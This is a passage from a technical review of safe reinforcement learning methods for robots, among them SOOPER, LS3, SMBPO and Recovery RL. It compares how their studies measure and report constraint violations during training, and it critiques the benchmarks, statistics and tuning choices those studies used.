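The formulas need a positive probability for every action, so the calculation mixes in a small share of uniformly random actions. This is harmless during training, because the robot never executes that mixture. The final policy, however, can give an unsafe action some probability. With two actions and a 1% random share, an action that the behaviour policy never takes has a probability of 0.5% in the mixture. If the network overestimates that action's value and puts it 1 above the safe action's, the final policy takes it 43% of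 the time at λ = 0.2. No training data can reveal this error, because the behaviour policy never tries the action.

For continuous actions, a separate network learns to approximate the final policy. Lim and colleagues train this network on states drawn from a Gaussian distribution instead of recorded states. Some of these states may lie outside the region that the behaviour policy visited, where the learned values are least reliable.

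One of the two test environments is FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, some of which are holes. The agent learned a better policy than the behaviour policy, and learned more steadily than ordinary Q-learning on the same data. This is a favourable test because untried actions keep their initial value of 0, which is also the value of falling into a hole.

In the other task, CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and an episode counts as unsafe if the pole tilts by more than 9°. When the behaviour policy imitated a hand-designed controller, the agent learned reliably with both discrete and continuous actions. Over most of the range of returns, its policies had a lower share of unsafe episodes than the comparison methods' policies with similar returns.

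Those shares come from testing policies that Lim and colleagues saved during training, so they exclude violations by the behaviour policy while it collected data. In practice, the method allows such violations with a small probability, because a network that imitates safe behaviour can still make mistakes. The proofs show that the value equation has exactly one solution and identify the best policy for it, but they do not limit how often that policy breaks a constraint.

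### SOOPER: falling back on a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets the new policy act during training and keeps a cautious policy in reserve. The cautious policy can come from a simulator or offline data, and it must meet the cost limit under all dynamics that are plausible at the start.

At each step t, the new policy proposes an action a. The robot executes it if

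cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s, a) < d

where d is the cost limit. Q_c estimates the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum reaches d, the cautious policy acts instead. Suppose d is 10 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 4. The robot executes a proposal that adds an estimated 5, but not one that adds 7.

The estimate has to be pessimistic because the dynamics are uncertain. SOOPER learns them with an ensemble of networks and adds a penalty to the predicted cost wherever the networks disagree. As the robot collects data, the disagreement shrinks and the new policy can act for longer.

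Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, error bars that always contain the true dynamics, and a large enough penalty on uncertainty. For a system with four state variables, γ = 0.99, a noise level of 0.1, error bars two standard deviations wide, and costs of up to 1 per step, their formula requires a penalty of at least about 5,900 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add about 6 to the predicted cost of each step, so the cautious policy would almost always be in control. In their experiments, the penalty is an adjustable setting, and raising it kept the cost within the limit more reliably but reduced the reward.

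The guarantee applies to average discounted cost, so it does not rule out a collision in a particular episode, especially late in the episode. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on individual states to future work.

The new policy learns inside the world model, where it can make mistakes without damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the switch whenever it can earn more by continuing safely. In tests without these early endings, costs stayed high on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car.

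SOOPER started from cautious policies trained under the wrong dynamics and stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks, while the comparison methods exceeded the limit on some. When it started instead from a policy trained on two million recorded steps of a navigation task, SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods.

These results cover the start of online learning, because Wendl and colleagues report the highest cost measured at any point in training. But each measurement is an average over up to 128 episodes, which could hide a few episodes with high costs. The published results don't include the number of episodes with a violation.

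SOOPER also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's average cost stayed within the limit while its reward roughly doubled. In a second experiment, the cautious policy came from 25,000 recorded steps on the real car (about ten minutes of driving), and the cost again stayed within the limit. The cost of a collision in this task equals the car's kinetic energy, so the car could touch a tyre gently without exceeding the limit.

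### The receding-horizon critic: correcting actions before a fall

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains a simulated four-legged robot without starting from a safe policy. Its critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for the next H steps. After each run, the program labels each state 1 if the robot did not fall within the next H steps and 0 if it did. An unsafe label counts for less when the fall came more steps after the state.

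As the robot improves, falls become rare, and a critic trained only on recent data may lose its ability to recognize them. The method therefore stores safe and unsafe examples separately and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. This keeps old accidents in the training data, but some came from earlier policies that made mistakes the current one would avoid, which can make the critic overestimate the current policy's risk. SQRL used only recent runs to prevent this.

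Five networks make up the critic, and the filter uses an average weighted towards the most pessimistic ones. At every step, it limits how far the safety score may drop:

new score ≥ previous score − 0.5 × (previous score − 0.5)

If the previous score was 0.9, the new one must be at least 0.7. When a proposed action falls short, the filter calculates the correction directly:

corrected action = proposed action + b × shortfall / ( ‖b‖² + σ²/1000 )

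Here b is the slope of the score with respect to the action, and σ is the disagreement between the networks. If an action scores 0.6 but must score 0.7, and the slope for a single motor is 0.5, the filter changes that motor's command by about 0.2. Because σ is in the denominator, more disagreement makes the correction smaller. This effect is tiny unless the slope is close to zero, where σ prevents extreme commands. UNISafe instead treats high disagreement as a violation.

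The policy trains with the filter in place. An extra loss trains it to propose actions that need less correction, by penalizing the squared difference between the policy's average action and the corrected action. Because the correction is a simple formula, the training algorithm can also calculate how a change in the policy would alter the filter's output. As the corrections get smaller, the robot depends less on the filter, and the filter's linear approximation of the score becomes more accurate.

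The tests exposed trained policies to pushes, noisy actions and uneven ground. With the filter, the robot completed more episodes than with standard PPO or with PPO and a learned barrier function. The critic needs falls during training to learn, but the study does not count them.

It also compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls, while random pushes disturbed the robot.

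| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall | Flat | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Average warning before a fall | Uneven | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Unsafe episodes predicted to be safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Unsafe episodes predicted to be safe | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted to be unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Safe episodes predicted to be unsafe | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |

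At 50 steps per second, a warning of 30 steps gives the robot 0.6 seconds to react. The new critic missed fewer falls but raised more false alarms. However, the study reports an accuracy of about 60% for both methods, which is too low to be consistent with these error rates, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A horizon of 25 steps worked best overall among the four tested. The filter often reacted too late with a horizon of one step and became too cautious with 50. But the list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value the main experiments used.

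*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* suggests fine-tuning the critic on real robots as future work. Doing so would bring back the original difficulty, because falls in the simulator may differ from real ones, and collecting real examples would require the robot to fall.

### Can a safe starting policy block better behaviour?

In Safe-Support Q-Learning, the agent can only learn about states that the behaviour policy visits. On CartPole with continuous actions, the method performed poorly when the behaviour policy came from recordings, while some comparison methods did better by extrapolating beyond the data. Lim and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and performance. More training would not remove the trade-off, because the behaviour policy never changes.

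SOOPER can go beyond its cautious policy, and it rewards the new policy for visiting states where the networks disagree. Without this reward, the agent might keep improving a mediocre route and never collect the data needed to show that a better one is safe. Wendl and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound is proportional to G^3.5 × √N, where G measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. It therefore guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if G grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

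In experiments with SOOPER, the starting policy helped more than it hindered. On a navigation task, SOOPER reached near-optimal reward from each of three cautious starting policies that differed in caution and performance. In a similar task with a goal half the size, agents whose new policy started from scratch failed to learn within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a trained policy and used simple braking as its fallback stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

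A cautious policy can still block a better route if it would be unsafe to hand control to that policy partway along. Suppose a skilled policy can get a robot across a narrow bridge, but the robot would fall if the cautious policy took over in the middle. SOOPER checks each action by predicting what would happen if the cautious policy took over right afterward, so it keeps the robot off the bridge even when the world model is perfect. The convergence proof excludes this case by assuming, in effect, that the cautious policy is at least as safe as the best policy from every state. For the robot to cross, an engineer would have to improve the cautious policy as well as the new one.

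## How the methods compare on violations during learning

The table below compares the main methods. SMBPO, from Thomas and colleagues, trains a policy on short simulated runs and heavily penalizes every simulated violation.

| Method | Data needed | Quantity learned | How it restricts actions | Model | Guarantee and main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMPC | One successful run | Cost-to-go of recorded states | A plan must end in a recorded state | Exact equations | No violations, if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system |
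| SAVED | Demonstrations, a constraint check | Dynamics, cost-to-go, region around past successes | A plan must end in the region and pass simulated checks | Learned | None |
| LS3 | Demonstrations and recorded violations, as images | Latent dynamics, value, safe-set and constraint classifiers | The same, in latent space | Learned | None |
| SQRL | A training phase in which violations do little harm | Discounted violation probability | Rejects risky actions | None | Discounted violation probability below a threshold, if the critic is exact and a safe action always exists |
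| CSC | Violations during the task itself | A deliberately high estimate of that probability | Rejects risky actions, limits policy updates | None | A bound on the violation rate, too loose to be informative in the experiments |
| Recovery RL | Recorded violations | Discounted violation probability, recovery policy | The recovery policy replaces risky actions | Optional | None |
| SMBPO | A constraint check | Dynamics, value with a penalty for violations | Only through the penalty | Learned | Safe actions in some states, if the predictions always include the true next state |
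| V-OCBF | A fixed dataset | Barrier function, dynamics | Makes the smallest sufficient correction | Learned | The system stays in the safe set, if the barrier and its slope are exact |
| MoViL | A fixed dataset | States from which the agent can stay safe | Certifies actions or picks the one with the lowest predicted cost | None | No unsafe state in the learned set, if the system is deterministic and all errors are small |
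| SOOPER | A cautious policy | World model, cost of handing over control | The cautious policy takes over | Learned | Average discounted cost within the limit, if the error bars always contain the true dynamics |

Most of these proofs assume something that a robot can't confirm from its own data, such as an exact critic. Comparing the methods on safety therefore means comparing their violations in experiments, which researchers count in different ways.

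### What each measure counts

If every violation means a repair, the total number of violations matters more than the violation rate, because a method with a low rate can still cause many violations if it learns slowly. Neither measure shows when the violations happen, so *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports the point in training by which 90% of them have occurred.

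An agent can do well on both measures without completing its task. During the first 100 iterations of SAVED's navigation tests, PETS with the 0-or-1 cost and the two model-free methods mostly satisfied the constraints, but Thananjeyan and colleagues report that none of the three ever reached the goal.

Dividing violations by successes corrects for this. In the Recovery RL experiments, Thananjeyan and colleagues instead divided successes by violations, after adding 1 to each count. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation cuts the score to 50.5. After 50 violations, one more lowers it only from 1.98 to 1.94. When violations are rare, the ranking can therefore depend on one or two of them.

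The fourth measure, average cost against a budget, is common on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and locomotion tasks. In the tasks used in *SB-TRPO* (2025), an agent adds to its cost by, for example, touching a hazard, moving one, leaving a safe region or exceeding a speed limit. A typical limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, an agent can spend 2.5% of its time in violation and still meet the limit.

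An average within the limit can also include episodes with high costs. Liu and colleagues tested TD3 with a Lagrange multiplier on a button-pressing task. Its average cost of 16.5 met the limit, but the standard deviation was 29.4. Since costs can't be negative, at least one episode must have had a cost of about 69 or more.

### LS3's violations and successes

Wilcox and colleagues report both success and violation rates over all of training, so violations per success can be calculated for each method.

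| Method | Rate, navigation | Rate, reaching | Rate, pushing | Per success, navigation | Per success, reaching | Per success, pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 0.6% | 14.6% | 3.3% | 0.017 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Soft actor-critic with Recovery RL | 0.1% | 14.2% | 5.4% | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| AWAC | 10.4% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0.33 | 1.56 | 23 |
| LS3 without the safe set | 1.9% | 24.7% | 12.2% | 0.023 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
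| LS3 | 0.5% | 10.2% | 10.7% | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

In the pushing task, LS3 violated constraints about three times as often as soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic's lower success rate (42.5% of episodes, compared with 64.8% for LS3) explains only part of the gap, though Wilcox and colleagues give it as the reason. LS3 still had about twice as many violations per success. This remaining difference is nearly three standard errors, assuming success and violation rates vary independently between runs.

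The order reverses in the reaching task, where LS3 has 0.12 violations per success and soft actor-critic has 0.29. This difference is less certain because it is about two standard errors.

Success is only a rough measure of how much danger a robot faced. In pushing, about 54% of the baseline's episodes ended with neither a success nor a violation, compared with about 25% for LS3. The robot may have spent those episodes pushing blocks near the edge of the table or moving around far from the blocks. Violations per minute spent near the edge would be a better comparison, but they can't be calculated from the published rates.

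Either method could also have fewer violations in total. LS3 needed at most 250 episodes to converge, which at a 10.7% violation rate means up to about 27 violations. At a steady 3.3%, soft actor-critic would reach the same total after about 810 episodes. If soft actor-critic needed more episodes than that to learn the task equally well, LS3 would cause fewer violations overall.

Adding the safe set cut the violation rate by more than half in navigation and reaching but made no clear difference in pushing. Wilcox and colleagues generally saw fewer violations in pushing when they set the planner's limit on predicted violations below the 20% used in the main experiments, so the 10.7% violation rate partly reflects how much risk they allowed.

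### What zero violations can prove

SAVED never violated a constraint in its navigation tasks. For each task, Thananjeyan and colleagues ran it three times for 100 iterations, which makes 300 episodes. If every episode had the same violation probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violation would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% at p = 0.00994, so the result rules out a violation rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. A robot with a 1% rate would average ten violations in 1,000 episodes. For large numbers of episodes, the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of episodes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

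The rate probably changes as the robot learns, so the 1% limit applies to the average over the first 100 iterations. A higher risk in the first few iterations or a risk that appears only later could go unnoticed.

The episodes are also not fully independent, because all 100 in a run use networks trained on overlapping data. If one unlucky set of networks made a robot crash repeatedly, the three runs would count as little more than three observations. With no violations in three runs, up to 63% of runs could still contain one. Reducing this uncertainty would take more runs with new random seeds rather than longer runs.

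### Tests by other researchers

Tests by other researchers are a useful check on a method, because researchers usually know best how to make their own methods work. In 2021, Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with Recovery RL, SQRL and two other methods that use a safety critic. They couldn't include CSC because its code was not public.

The four tasks used simulated robots that hop, run, or walk on two or four legs. A violation was a fall or, for the running robot, its head touching the ground. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the robots would not learn safety from the reward. They plotted each policy's reward against the total violations so far, averaged over five runs. SMBPO earned similar or better rewards than Recovery RL and SQRL with far fewer violations. Without a penalty, SMBPO learned about as quickly, but the robots fell more often. Increasing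 the penalty reduced falls and slowed learning.

Thomas and colleagues invented SMBPO, so this test is independent only for the other methods. SMBPO also had the advantage of being able to check whether any simulated state was a violation, whereas the critics in Recovery RL and SQRL learn only from violations that have happened.

The settings of those critics may have been another disadvantage. Thomas and colleagues tried discounts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and risk thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With the values they selected, even a perfect critic would reject an action only one to three steps before a certain fall, while SMBPO simulated ten steps ahead. None of the combinations they tried gives more than four steps of warning, compared with six for SQRL's default settings.

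SMBPO's proof uses the worst prediction in the ensemble, but its implementation uses the average, because using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore. The proof covers only deterministic systems.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, in which an action is irrecoverable if even the safest behaviour afterwards leads to a violation with probability at least p. They assume that the violation then happens within H steps with probability at least q. One of their conditions on the penalty divides by qγᴴ − p. Since q can't exceed p, the divisor is negative, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no penalty satisfies the inequality behind the formula.

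The outside tests described earlier, from *Learning Barrier Certificates* and *SafeRL-Kit*, were also unfavourable to Recovery RL.

### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes Safety-Gymnasium as a test of whether agents can learn a task without sacrificing safety during training, but many results on the benchmark describe policies after training. In the paper's experiments, approximate safety filters greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agents performed at least as well as the constrained baselines.

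Liu and colleagues, for example, tested policies after one to three million training steps. They ran the comparison to evaluate their own method, SGPC, but had not invented any of the seven baselines. The average cost was within the limit of 25 on two of eight tasks for CPO, four for soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier, six for CUP and seven for CVPO. CUP and CVPO also limit how much each update changes the policy. On a running task with a speed limit, soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 195. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training ended, so they might have done better with more data.

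In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster benchmark, with some tasks adapted from Safety-Gymnasium. They trained seven safe methods and standard PPO for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs each. The table shows how often each method's final policy had an average cost below 25, and how often it earned the highest reward among the methods below that limit.

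| Method | Within the limit, of 24 | Highest reward within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed cost penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO Sauté | 6 | 1 |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 3 | 2 |

The method that met the limit most often rarely earned the highest reward. P3O, which raises its penalty when costs are too high, had the most wins but exceeded the limit in seven cases. Learning from camera images lowered rewards and made it harder to stay within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method, not even PPO without constraints, learned anything useful from images.

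Other recent results show the same trade-off between reward and safety. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two older constrained methods, PCPO and IPO, earned more reward than the proposed method on Safety-Gymnasium but failed to find a policy within the limit of 25. *CAPSULE* (2026) counted violations over a million training steps on simulated robots. On a hopping robot, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier violated the constraints most often, and it earned more reward because it ignored them.

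Goodall and Belardinelli used Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, to compare methods that learn with a world model. AMBS is an earlier method that blocks unsafe actions.

| Method | Return, easier task | Violation rate, easier task | Return, harder task | Violation rate, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, ignoring safety | 22.2 | 5.6% | 20.6 | 18.8% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% | 12.7 | 3.4% |
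| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.4% | 6.4 | 1.3% |
| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.5% | 7.9 | 2.1% |

Both blocking methods violated constraints less often than the Lagrangian method, but their returns were lower, and much lower on the harder task. The differences between RECREG and AMBS are small compared with the variation between runs.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Tomilin and colleagues tested SAVED, LS3, SQRL, CSC or Recovery RL, and Tomilin and colleagues list the absence of model-based methods as a limitation. Both groups' results are therefore good evidence of how Lagrangian and similar methods perform, but they can't be used to rank the methods that learn a safe set or a recovery policy.

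### Why DSRL scores say little about online learning

DSRL is a public collection of recorded trajectories from simulated robot and driving tasks, for testing offline safe reinforcement learning. In the usual test, a method trains a policy on a fixed dataset, then the finished policy runs in the simulator and is scored on its reward and its average cost relative to a limit. The policy doesn't learn while it runs in the simulator, so the score doesn't measure the violations that would occur if it did.

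Suppose a policy trained offline always drives down the middle of a wide corridor, while its safety critic wrongly rates driving into the walls as safe. The policy never goes near the walls, so its cost is zero. Once it starts learning online, it may find that cutting the corners earns more reward, and the critic would not stop it from hitting a wall. A second policy with the same cost but an accurate critic would be much safer to train further.

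Errors of this kind occur in practice. FOCAL met every cost limit in its offline tests even though its critic missed some dangerous actions. The opposite error, discouraging unfamiliar actions, can also go unnoticed until online learning begins, as happened with CPQ.

A low DSRL cost still helps researchers choose the policy that takes the first online actions. To measure safety during learning, they would have to keep updating that policy in the simulator and count every violation from the first episode onward.

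### Violations left out of the count

Many methods learn about danger from violations that happen before the published count begins.

| Method | Violations outside the main published count |
|---|---|
| SAVED | None in the demonstrations |
| LS3 | 50 recorded runs each in navigation and reaching, and some of 300 recorded runs in pushing |
| SQRL | All falls during pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot |
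| CSC | None in the main experiments, which include early training |
| Recovery RL | 363 to 3,466 recorded transitions in the simulated tasks, and 649 on the surgical robot |

Including the violations in the recorded runs can change a comparison. Over 250 episodes of the reaching task, LS3's violation rate corresponds to about 26 violations and soft actor-critic's to about 37. Including the 50 recorded runs brings LS3's total to about 76. In navigation, LS3 would have about one violation online, in addition to 50 in the recordings.

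Adding deliberate and accidental failures together may be unfair to LS3, because deliberate failures can be gentler and the recordings can be used for several tasks. A robot owner would still want to know how many of each occurred.

### Unequal data and tuning

In the LS3 experiments, soft actor-critic learned only from the successful demonstrations, while LS3, AWAC and the critic in Recovery RL also learned from the recorded failures. Wilcox and colleagues tried training soft actor-critic's value function on all the data, but it performed worse.

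The Recovery RL experiments were more even because all the critics trained on the same recordings. In the block tasks, every method also received the same 1,000 steps of task demonstrations. The unconstrained and fixed-penalty baselines had no critic, so they did not use the recorded failures. Thomas and colleagues used the published Recovery RL code but do not specify whether they also gave its critic recorded failures, which could matter a great deal because Recovery RL depends heavily on them.

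Tuning can also favour one method. Thananjeyan and colleagues first chose the discount and risk threshold that worked best for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods that have a critic. They tuned the penalty weights of most of those methods separately. Sharing the values means that all the critics train in the same way, but a different discount or threshold might have suited SQRL better. Thomas and colleagues tuned their methods in the same order.

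The settings for Recovery RL in the LS3 experiments are more puzzling. For the reaching task, Wilcox and colleagues list a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.7. With an accurate critic, an action certain to cause a violation at the next step would score only 0.55, so the recovery policy would never take over in time. This may explain why adding Recovery RL barely changed the violation rate, from 14.6% to 14.2%. The listed settings for the surgical robot are the same, and those for pushing allow only one step of warning. Wilcox and colleagues had tried three or four settings per simulated task and kept the one that performed best. Four of the five LS3 authors had also worked on Recovery RL, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain these settings.

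Tomilin and colleagues measured how much such choices can matter. On the easiest level of their tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a method's final score extended about 40% of the mean in each direction with three runs, the number used in SAVED's tests. With five runs, it extended 22%. In two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. Tuning a single setting could also reverse a ranking. When they reduced the maximum size of PPO's policy updates in a pushing task, the rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS.
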